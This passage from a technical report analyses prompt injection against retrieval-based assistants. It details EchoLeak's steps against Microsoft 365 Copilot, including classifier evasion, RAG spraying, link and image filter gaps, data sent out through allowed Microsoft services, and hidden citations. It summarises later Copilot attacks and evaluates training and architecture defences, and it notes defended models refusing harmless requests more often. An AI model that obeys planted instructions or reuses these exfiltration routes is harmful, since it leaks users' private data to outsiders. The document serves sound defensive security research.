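An attacker can also exploit an assistant's caution when sources disagree. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted single documents that described invented conflicts between sources. In more than 79 per cent of cases, the models replied fluently but gave no useful answer. Most of the tests used small, older models, but the result suggests that an outsider who can't get the assistant to accept a false address might still stop the employee from getting the right one.

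Weighting passages by author would favour HR over a stranger, provided that the software still has a reliable record of who wrote each one. It can't infer the author from the passage itself, because planted text can include signals of authority. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes such texts. Even an accurate record doesn't help if the weights only rank passages against each other, because a passage retrieved alone ranks first whatever its weight.

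The assistant could instead refuse to answer when its only source is someone outside the company, but whether an outsider is a good source depends on the question. Refusing would be right for the receipts address but wrong for a question about when a supplier will deliver, because the supplier's email may be both the only source and the best one. A company could write rules for a few subjects where a false answer would be costly, such as expenses and bank details, and have the assistant tell the employee when it has found nothing from the responsible department.

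## EchoLeak: from one received email to leaked company data

In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an outsider sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, private data from Copilot's context window went to the outsider's server. The attack didn't require the employee to act on false information, such as a false receipts address.

Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim published the details in June, after the fix. The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), written for Aim, describes each stage of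 the attack and the safeguards that failed.

"Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. The victim still has to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, so the researchers had to make retrieval likely.

### An email addressed to a person

Microsoft uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise prompt injections, to stop malicious text before it reaches Copilot's model. The researchers got past them by addressing the email's instructions to its human recipient, without mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI.

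A lot of ordinary business mail tells the recipient to do something, such as fill in a form or send a figure to finance. A classifier strict enough to block the researchers' email might also block much of this mail. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, while attackers can vary the topic, tone and language as they like. He considers detection inherently difficult but not impossible.

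The model followed the instructions even though they were written as if for the email's recipient. Ravia's explanation is that GPT-4, the model behind Copilot at the time, could follow complex, unstructured instructions. Another possible reason is that an assistant works on the recipient's behalf, so instructions for the recipient look much like instructions for the assistant. Ravia reports no experiment on this point.

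### One email on many topics

Next, the email had to get into Copilot's context window. It passed the permission check like any other mail, so the only obstacle Ravia describes at this stage is relevance ranking, which Microsoft designed for search rather than security.

The researchers used what they call RAG spraying, which spreads the malicious text over many embeddings so that more kinds of question will retrieve it. An attacker can do this with several emails, or with one long email that the software cuts into many chunks. The researchers chose the long email, disguised it as a set of guides to subjects such as onboarding, leave of absence and common HR questions, and repeated the instructions under each heading. An attacker could instead study the target and write an email on one subject the target is likely to ask about, but Ravia says this gives a fairly poor retrieval rate, because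 only questions close to that subject will retrieve the email.

In the notation used earlier, an email with chunks p₁ to pₘ gets into the top K for a question q if its best chunk does:

maxᵢ sim(E(q), E(pᵢ)) > s_K

Suppose a question about expenses has the embedding (1, 0), a question about leave has (0, 1), and s_K is 0.80 for both. An email that covers both subjects equally, stored as a single chunk, might have the embedding (0.71, 0.71). It scores 0.71 on each question, so the retriever does not return it for either. If the software instead splits the email into two chunks with the embeddings (0.85, 0.53) and (0.40, 0.92), the first scores 0.85 on expenses and the second scores 0.92 on leave. The retriever then returns a chunk of the email for either question, and both chunks contain the instructions.

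The researchers had also considered a more sophisticated method, in which an attacker could in theory add random characters to one instruction to make many variants, spread evenly among the possible embeddings. They found that adding random characters to a text could lower its cosine similarity to the original to 0.7 on one of OpenAI's embedding models, which is lower than the model's score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. They expected a language model to understand the altered text anyway. But the method requires knowing which embedding model the target uses, and Microsoft doesn't publish that for Copilot. The plain headings were enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics, although Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

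### LLM scope violation

The email directed the model to the most sensitive information elsewhere in its context window. That could include documents Copilot had retrieved, the whole chat history, and details it loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The researchers didn't need to know what was there, because the model chose which information was most sensitive.

The safeguard at this stage was access control. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, and only within their own permissions. This failed because the model was a confused deputy, like Gemini in the calendar attack.

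Ravia calls this step an LLM scope violation, meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In his view, an email from outside the organisation should not be able to refer to data from inside it.

Ravia argues that a more precise name can lead to a more precise defence, and gives the example of buffer overflows in older software, where a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. Engineers gave a separate name to overflows on the stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of its current tasks. He thinks this helped them develop stack canaries, values that a program places on the stack and checks for signs of overwriting.

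Willison (2025) doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term. He sees it as the original problem with prompt injection, which is that a language model processes all its tokens together and can't take their source into account. This slightly overstates the problem, since role tags leave traces in a model's activations. But he is right that the pattern is old, because any injection that steals data has to refer to something outside the injected text. Ravia also says that indirect prompt injection is the best existing category for EchoLeak.

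A defence that detects scope violations as they happen would also be hard to build. An operating system can record when a program opens a file, but a model's attention mechanism can draw on any earlier token at every step, so there is no separate event to record when an email leads the model to use a salary figure. And some references to inside data are legitimate. If a supplier emails to ask for an order number and the employee tells Copilot to draft a reply, the supplier's text directs the model to company data with the employee's approval. The defence would have to infer from the employee's request whether they had consented.

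### From the answer to the attacker's server

The private data still had to get from Copilot's answer to the attacker. The researchers first tried instructions that made the model write a link to the attacker's server with the data in the address. If the employee clicked the link, the server would record the address, including the data.

Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. But Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses, allows more than one way of writing a link, and the filter caught the usual one but missed others.

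The researchers then replaced the link with an image so that the employee wouldn't have to click. When a browser displays a page, it automatically requests each image from its address, and that request can carry data just as a click can. Copilot's filter also covered images, but it had the same gap.

The remaining safeguard was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material for a web page. The attacker's domain wasn't on the list for images, so the browser blocked requests to it. But the list did include many Microsoft domains, and the researchers searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. One in SharePoint worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but another in Teams needed no invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and the Teams service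 contacted the attacker's server with the private data still in the address.

The browser obeyed the content security policy throughout. The policy controls which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do afterwards. Willison criticises the list of allowed servers as too wide, but even a short list would have failed to stop the leak if it had included that Teams service.

Copilot normally cites its sources, so the employee might still have noticed a stranger's email among them. The researchers prevented this by instructing the email's "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its citations. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had made Copilot omit a citation in a similar way. If software listed every retrieved chunk without involving the model, an instruction in a chunk couldn't keep that chunk off the list.

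### How good the evidence is

Aim had a commercial interest in the result, since it sold protection for AI systems, and Ravia's report recommends the company's own guardrails against scope violations. The report also gives no overall success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack worked. But Microsoft confirmed the flaw. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that the company first tried, without success, to block the attack's pathways in the affected apps. It had a fix ready by April but found further flaws in May, so the process took nearly five months.

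The attack was a demonstration, and according to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), describes the same sequence of bypasses as Ravia. Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true in the sense that Copilot was a product in use. Their recommendations include access rules based on provenance, which would address the scope violation, and a stricter content security policy.

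Whether EchoLeak was the first such attack depends on how such attacks are defined. Willison describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia argues that in those cases the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious content, or the attacker could only steal a narrow range of data. EchoLeak's main advance was probably combining known weaknesses to remove these limits.

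### The conditions for data theft

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text an attacker may have written, and has a way of sending data out. He expects the same kind of theft wherever a system has all three. In EchoLeak, the private data came from the employee's files and conversation, the attacker's text came from the email, and the image request was the way out. The attack also works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions, but as the previous sections showed, developers can't count on it to refuse.

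The three conditions have to be present in the same session, but they can be spread across messages. EchoLeak also worked in conversations with several turns. If an employee asks Copilot about a colleague's salary and later, in the same conversation, about leave, an email retrieved only for the second question can still expose the salary. Starting a new conversation would remove the salary from the context window, although an assistant that can run searches on its own might retrieve it again.

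Two of the conditions are hard to remove from an office assistant, because it is supposed to read private data and many of the emails people ask about come from outside the company. Blocking the routes by which data can leave looks easier, since few people need Copilot to load images from unfamiliar servers. But a company may not recognise that a feature can leak data until somebody uses it to do so.

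Willison (2026) gives an example from May 2026, when Copilot's Cowork agent could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. These emails could leak data even though they went only to the user, because they could contain an image from an outside server, and opening the message triggered a request to that server. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login. An image address is too short to contain most documents, but it can contain one of these links, which lets the attacker download the whole file.

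Willison's conditions apply only to data theft. A planted falsehood, such as the wrong address for receipts, can do harm even if the model has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

### Later attacks on Copilot

Researchers disclosed three more attacks on Copilot in 2026. Each resulted in data theft, but they started in different ways.

| Attack | Disclosed | Where the attacker's text is | What the victim does | How the data gets out |
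|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Email | Asks a question | Image request through Teams |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Link to Copilot's search page | Clicks the link | Image request through Bing |
| ChatMate | August 2026 | Document | Asks about the document | Code that escapes its sandbox |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | Email | Makes a normal request | Image request through Bing, a generated file, or code |

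SearchLeak delivers its instructions through a link rather than a retrieved document. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which has the attacker's text in the part meant for a search query. Copilot treated this text as a request and carried it out. Even a model that always distinguished the user's question from retrieved text would probably have obeyed, because the attacker's text arrived in place of the question.

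The later stages resemble EchoLeak. Copilot searched the victim's mail and wrote an image address containing, for example, an email's subject line, which might include a security code. Microsoft's safeguard disabled image code in the answer only after the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as the model wrote it, had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, a permitted domain with a service that fetches images from any address it receives. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which it rated critical.

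*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), from the research group of Rubrik, another security company, describes an attack that starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. Hidden text in the document gets Copilot to run code that escapes its sandbox, an isolated environment for tasks such as calculations. The attacker can then send a prompt to the victim's Copilot over a live connection, read the full answer and decide what to ask next. EchoLeak's attacker, by contrast, had to write all the instructions in advance, without knowing what Copilot would find.

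*ReLeak* is the closest of the three to EchoLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), from Cato AI Labs, reports three more zero-click attacks. The lab is the former Aim research team, which Cato Networks acquired with the rest of Aim in September 2025. The team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. As in EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that got past Microsoft's protections against injection, but the attacks sent the data out in different ways.

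One attack used an image request through Bing. In another, Copilot created a file containing an address with private data in it, and Microsoft's background software later contacted that address. A content security policy can't block this request because the victim's browser doesn't make it. The researchers carried out this attack with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the data could leave after the conversation had ended. The third attack sent the data directly from code running in Copilot's sandbox, even though Microsoft says in its documentation that the sandbox blocks outgoing traffic.

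The researchers reported these flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. When the findings came out, only the sandbox flaw had a public entry in the catalogue, with a high severity rating. The other two therefore had less independent confirmation.

The researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. They have a commercial reason to say so, and Microsoft patched these flaws faster than EchoLeak. But the criticism seems fair regarding the routes by which data can leave. Microsoft had already fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, yet the researchers could still get data out through Bing, possibly through a different Bing service.

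### Attacks outside research

Researchers have repeatedly used planted text to take data from a widely used mail and file assistant, but none of these disclosures documents a theft by a real attacker. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato knew of none affected by ReLeak. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration with no reports of active exploitation. Lahav likewise presents ChatMate as a demonstration.

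Such thefts would be hard for a victim to notice, however. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser contacted only a Microsoft domain, which would look normal in the company's network records. Microsoft could find victims more easily because its Teams service contacted the attacker's server. Its statement about EchoLeak is therefore better evidence than a security company's remark that it knows of no affected customers, although Ravia doesn't report how Microsoft checked.

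## Training and redesigning models to separate sources

EchoLeak worked because Copilot's model carried out instructions from a stranger's email. Developers try to prevent this by training models on examples of injected instructions. Some researchers instead change the architecture, so that the model receives a source label with every token. Training works well against known attacks but much less well against attackers who adapt to it. The new architectures have rarely been tested against adaptive attackers.

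### How developers train an instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks sources to determine whose instruction a model should follow when two conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained one into GPT-3.5 Turbo. System messages ranked highest, then user messages, and finally the results of searches and other tools.

Some training examples taught the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher-ranked ones. The researchers made these by splitting a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and putting the parts in messages of different rank. The target was the answer the whole request would have produced. Other examples contained a lower-ranked instruction that the model should ignore, and the target was the answer it would have given without that instruction.

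For search results, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections, rewarding it when they misled the first model. They inserted these injections into the results and kept the original answer as the target. For the expenses assistant, such an example would contain the outsider's request for subject lines, and its target would be an ordinary answer about expenses with no subject lines.

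The trained model was up to 63 per cent more robust on the main tests than a version trained without such examples. It was also up to 34 per cent more robust against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. However, it refused harmless requests more often on two tests designed to resemble attacks, and the researchers thought powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

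A later OpenAI paper, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), states the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share at least one answer

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they share none

A lower-ranked instruction narrows the choice of answers if it is compatible with everything above it, and otherwise has no effect.

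In the expenses example, a single answer can include the citations required by the system prompt, the claim instructions the employee wanted, and the subject lines requested in the outsider's email. The rule as written therefore allows the outsider's request, even if the software puts the email in a tool message, because the request does not conflict with any higher-priority instruction. The rule would block a request to leave out the citations. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in a search result, whether or not it conflicted with the user's request. A developer could also add a rule to the system prompt against following instructions in documents, so that the outsider's request would conflict with it.

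Training of this kind makes the choice of role tag more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that even ordinary chat data reinforce the ranking of roles, because the answers in them almost always follow the system prompt. The model learns to give more weight to whatever is in a privileged message, so a developer who puts retrieved mail there gives the senders more influence over the model.

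*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five ranks and a training method that penalises serious violations more heavily. The extra ranks could in principle place a colleague's email above a stranger's, but only if the software kept a record of who wrote each one.

### StruQ and SecAlign

Shortly before OpenAI's paper, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models on a simpler scheme with two levels, instructions and data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, in which a front end marks the data with reserved tokens and deletes imitations of those tokens from the data. The model trains on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data. In both cases, the target answer responds only to the genuine instruction.

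StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to below 2 per cent. It was less effective against GCG, which uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of tokens that makes the attacker's preferred output more likely. GCG's success rate on a Llama model fell from 97 per cent to 58 per cent.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attributed this weakness to StruQ's training objective. Let x be a prompt that contains an injection, y_w the answer to the genuine instruction and y_l the answer to the injected one. StruQ's training minimises

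L_StruQ = −log p(y_w | x)

This formula does not contain y_l. A language model can write a vast number of different answers, so training can make y_w more probable by making harmless alternatives less probable, while leaving the probability of y_l almost unchanged.

SecAlign trains on pairs of answers and rewards the model for preferring y_w to y_l. It minimises

L_SecAlign = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where r(y) = β log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) )

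p_ref is the probability the model assigned to the answer before this training, so r measures how much more or less likely the answer has become. The constant β is 0.1, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose y_w starts with a probability of 0.4 and y_l with 0.5. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities.) Training then lowers the probability of y_l to 0.05, and the difference shifts to other answers. StruQ's loss stays at 0.92 because p(y_w) has not changed. SecAlign's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, so its training favours the change.

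A program can make the pairs of preferred and rejected answers without human labelling. It takes an instruction from one example in a public dataset and adds it to the data in another example. In the paper's illustration, the genuine task is to write a Python function that checks for prime numbers, and the added instruction is to say whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct.

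The researchers tested SecAlign on 208 tasks with an injection that told the model to print a particular word. An attack succeeded if the answer began with that word. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack that used automated optimisation.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

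SecAlign did not make either model less useful on a general test of answer quality. The results looked strong at the time because the researchers had run these attacks on the model after its training, with full access to its weights.

### Training against an attacker model

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, against injections that changed during training. Each task had a high-ranking rule that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker model without safety guardrails wrote a lower-ranked message, saw whether the current version of GPT-5-Mini broke the rule, and kept revising the message until it gave up or ran out of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then trained on the final message.

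On average across 16 tests, the model kept to the hierarchy in 94.1 per cent of cases, up from 84.1 per cent. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, which tried to make the model send malicious emails and take other harmful actions, resistance rose from 44 to 100 per cent. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, resistance rose only from 88 to 91 per cent. Both injection tests used fixed attacks.

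OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their messages. Successful attackers split a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, which gave them a reason to keep trying the harder combinations.

| Model | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |

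Training cut the testers' success rate by two thirds, even though they made more attempts against the trained model. But the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks, which probably helped the trained model. Most of them required the model to keep to a simple rule, which is quite different from protecting a mailbox.

The success rate per attempt was 0.4 per cent after training, so an attacker's chances depend heavily on the number of attempts. An outsider who emails an employee can't usually see whether an injection worked. But they could buy a licence for the same assistant, practise on their own mailbox and send only the version that worked.

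The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed copy of the trained GPT-5-Mini. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily, so the model's training had made successful attacks harder to find without eliminating them.

### Attacks that adapt to the training

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

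In each round of the automated attacks, a language model generates several injections, the software tries each one on the defended model and scores the result, and the best attempts become the starting point for the next round. In one version, each round also updates the attacking model's weights, so it gets better at writing injections for that defence.

This method succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Meta SecAlign, a later, improved version of SecAlign, allowed only 2 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools to complete office tasks. An adaptive search raised the attack success rate to 96 per cent. The rate against spotlighting, which marks retrieved text without any training, rose from about 1 per cent to more than 95 per cent on the same benchmark.

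Most of the successful attacks on the trained defences imitated system messages. StruQ's front end deletes reserved tokens, but the attacks imitated the wording of a system message, as one would expect from role confusion. Another approach, which succeeded against a different defence, presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of help in these tests, with no tight limit on computing power and a score after every attempt. They argue that this is the right way to test a defence, because security testing assumes that the attacker knows the system and has ample resources. The results show that a determined attacker can find working attacks, but they don't show that an ordinary criminal would.

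A second group has since reported similar results on newer models in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small model to rewrite injections against each target and tested it on held-out goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool results. The table compares InjecAgent's fixed attacks with the most successful trained attacker.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Strongest trained attacker |
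|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign training | 0% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign training | 5% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 36% |

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to follow an instruction hierarchy, which stopped all the fixed attacks but almost none of the adapted ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, did much better than the open models, but anyone who judged it only by its perfect score on the fixed attacks would have badly overestimated its security.

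Nasr and colleagues compare defences like StruQ to early attempts to protect image classifiers by training them on a fixed set of manipulated images. Those attempts failed against new manipulations. Training gave meaningful protection only when each step included a search for the most effective manipulation, and then only against the kind of manipulation it searched for. Guo and colleagues' method is closer to this second approach, possibly because Nasr also co-wrote that paper. It also takes a lot of computation, because every training step requires a new search for attacks.

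### What training can teach by mistake

Training rewards a model for giving the target answer, whatever cue led to it. If the genuine instruction comes first in every training example and the injected one comes last, a model can get every example right by always following the first instruction, regardless of its source.

SecAlign's training pairs put the user's instruction before the outside text. The expenses template puts the retrieved mail before the employee's question, so a model that had learned to follow whatever came first would obey an outsider's instructions in the mail over the employee's. Nobody has shown that SecAlign models have learned to do this, but a 2025 study by Wang and others, cited by Ye and colleagues, found that training on fixed pairings of roles and tasks can teach a model a shortcut that bypasses the roles.

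Shilov and colleagues found signs of a related problem in prompts that contained no attack. They gave models school-level maths problems, either alone or after a worked example. Llama 3.3 70B solved about 93 per cent of them either way. With SecAlign training, it solved 92.2 per cent without an example but only 2 per cent with one. All the text in these prompts was trusted, so a model that had learned only to ignore instructions in untrusted data should have scored as well as it did without the training.

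The researchers suspect that SecAlign taught the model patterns specific to its training examples, each of which consists of a single exchange. A prompt with a worked example contains two questions, and the model may have treated the second as an injection. In longer conversations, the SecAlign version of Llama also completed far fewer of the user's instructions once untrusted text had appeared, while the original model completed nearly all of them.

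Guo and colleagues tried to prevent another shortcut, refusing whenever a password or other secret comes up. They added tasks in which harmless requests look forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model's average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7 instead of 94.1 per cent. But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95 to 83.1 per cent, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent.

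An email assistant needs similar examples, such as employees who ask for a list of their own recent subject lines.

### Segment embeddings and ASIDE

A conventional model's first layer gives a token the same embedding regardless of who wrote it. Wallace and colleagues suggested that future work explore special embeddings for messages of different rank.

Tong Wu and colleagues proposed such a method later in 2024, under the name instructional segment embeddings. For each source s, the model learns an offset, v_s, and adds it to the embedding of every token x from that source:

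e(x, s) = E[x] + v_s

If a token's embedding is (3, 4) and the offset for data is (1, −2), the model starts from (4, 2) when the token appears in a document.

In ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues use a fixed rotation instead of a learned offset. The method leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3).

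The pairs (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have length 5, since √(3² + 4²) = √((−4)² + 3²) = 5. Their dot product is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so they are at right angles. The same is true of every other pair, so the whole rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it.

The rotation adds no parameters, and developers can apply it to an existing model and then fine-tune. A separate embedding table for data would double the number of embedding parameters. It would also need a lot of training text labeled as instruction or data, and text from the web doesn't have these labels.

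In the notation used earlier, a model of this kind computes

P(next token | x₁, …, xₙ, s₁, …, sₙ; θ)

where sᵢ is the source label of token i. Two prompts with identical words can now lead to different probabilities if their labels differ. The software assigns the labels, and nothing an outsider writes in an email can change them.

However, the labels can separate only the sources that the software can distinguish. If the software labels all retrieved text as data, the model still can't tell an employee's note asking for subject lines from an outsider's email with the same wording.

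### How well ASIDE works

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with no examples of attacks. They fine-tuned conventional versions the same way, using special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining what was data. The table gives the attack success rate on two indirect prompt injection benchmarks.

| Model | BIPIA-text, conventional | BIPIA-text, ASIDE | StruQ-ID, conventional | StruQ-ID, ASIDE |
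|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 4.8% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 3.0% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.3% | 14.5% | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.2% | 2.8% | 47.0% | 8.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% | 0.5% | 33.4% | 9.6% |
| Average | 14.7% | 4.9% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The averages combine very different results. On StruQ-ID, ASIDE made almost no difference to two of the Llama models. The biggest drop was on Qwen 3, but the results for its conventional version varied widely between training runs. ASIDE also raised the models' separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 points, usually with little effect on how often they carried out genuine instructions. Models with segment embeddings, trained in the same way, did about as well on average as the conventional versions.

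One experiment supports the claim that the rotation itself makes an ASIDE model less likely to follow injected instructions. The researchers took a trained model and gave the tokens of an injected instruction unrotated embeddings, changing nothing else. The model then followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

These models all had 7 to 13 billion parameters, each test was a single exchange, and the benchmarks used fixed attacks. Leaving attacks out of the training made it easier to measure the effect of the architecture, but the results don't show how well ASIDE would work combined with training like SecAlign's.

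Later tests were less encouraging. Shilov and colleagues applied ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, and the resulting model rarely produced usable tool calls. It completed 10 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo and almost none in three other benchmarks. The cause may be the training data, which again consisted of single exchanges without tools. Unfamiliarity with the method is a less likely explanation, because three of the researchers who developed ASIDE also worked on this study. Until this problem is solved, ASIDE is of little use for an assistant that has to search a mailbox.

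### Why a label does not force obedience

ASIDE gives the model reliable information about each token's source. With ASIDE, a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly in the first layer, and it separated them better in later layers than it did in the other versions of the model. With segment embeddings, the probe also started out perfect, but its accuracy then fell to roughly what it was for the conventional model. This may explain why segment embeddings helped so little.

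The ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 still followed 41.3 per cent of the injections in StruQ-ID. The data label is another input to the model, and the weights determine its effect. Training can make the model less likely to act on text labelled as data, but nothing in the architecture prevents it from doing so.

A stricter rule is hard to build because the model must use information from the retrieved emails to answer the employee's question. The same attention mechanism that passes on the procedure for claiming expenses can also pass on an injected instruction. Blocking attention to data tokens would stop the injection, but it would also prevent the assistant from using the emails.

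*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) tested a model that receives an origin label with every token and suppresses the influence of untrusted tokens. On Llama 3 8B, the design reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 50.71 to 1.44 per cent. According to the paper, this works because an attacker can change the words but not their labels, and so cannot make untrusted text count as trusted.

Even so, an attacker doesn't need to change the label, only to find words that affect the answer despite it. The test also required GCG to find a single string that worked across many prompts, which is harder than attacking one prompt at a time. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based methods like GCG unreliable and recommended attacks that work directly on the text, so the low figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

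Shilov and colleagues' own defence changes the attention mechanism. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which determine how much each position takes in from every earlier token. Their method multiplies a head's attention to a token by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, which depends on whether the token is trusted. The head then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

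attention to token j = g_j exp(z_j) / Σ_k g_k exp(z_k)

Here z_j is the head's original score for token j, and g_j is the gate. Suppose a head scores the employee's question and the outsider's instruction equally, so each gets half of its attention. If training sets the gates to 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the question gets 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, and the instruction gets 9 per cent. Another head that might be important for copying facts can keep its gate for untrusted text open.

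Training adjusts the gates, of which gpt-oss-20b needs 18,432, and leaves the model's other weights unchanged. This probably explains why the method did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks, including the maths problems with worked examples. The strongest trained attacker succeeded 10 per cent of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 1 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. The corresponding rates for SecAlign were 85 and 82 per cent respectively. The researchers also report that the method resists adaptive attacks better than ASIDE does.

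These are the best results so far for this kind of defence, but they come from its designers. The attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded so rarely during training that it had little to learn from, and one trained against the SecAlign version did better. A more patient attacker might succeed more than 10 per cent of the time. With full access to the weights, the researchers could still break the gated model in half of the test cases, though this took about three times as much computing power as breaking the undefended model.

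### When the user wants the document's instructions followed

Strict separation suits tasks in which a document is only a source of information. Shilov and colleagues cite summarising a web page and extracting facts from a document as examples. Zverev and colleagues likewise designed ASIDE for software where it is clear in advance which text is data, and left general-purpose assistants for later work.

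Employees also ask assistants to act on documents, with requests such as "Fill in my claim the way the HR policy says." The policy might contain instructions to list receipts by date and convert foreign amounts into pounds. A model that never followed instructions in data could describe these steps but would not apply them when filling in the form. Wallace and colleagues recognised that never following lower-ranked instructions would prevent injections but make a model much less useful. They still applied that rule to browsing and tools, and described it as something to refine.

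In principle, the model could keep the policy labelled as data and still do what the employee wants, because she gave the instruction and the policy only supplies the details. But SecAlign's training always treats a response to an instruction in the data as wrong, and so do Wallace and colleagues' examples with search results. A model trained only on such examples cannot learn that the employee's request matters. It would need examples that pair the same document with different requests, only some of which ask the model to carry out the document's instructions.

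The software could instead relabel the policy as instructions for that one request. Every sentence in the policy would then get the new label, including any that an attacker had added. The software would also have to identify which document the employee meant. If it relabelled all three retrieved chunks, the outsider's request for subject lines would have the same label as the employee's words.

Requests that cover several people's messages are harder still. If the employee says, "Deal with this morning's email," the messages may include reasonable requests, such as a supplier asking for an order number or a colleague asking for a meeting. The outsider's request arrives the same way and has the same label. To treat it differently, the assistant needs to know what each sender is entitled to ask for, and a label that only distinguishes instructions from data doesn't include that.

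## Controls outside the model

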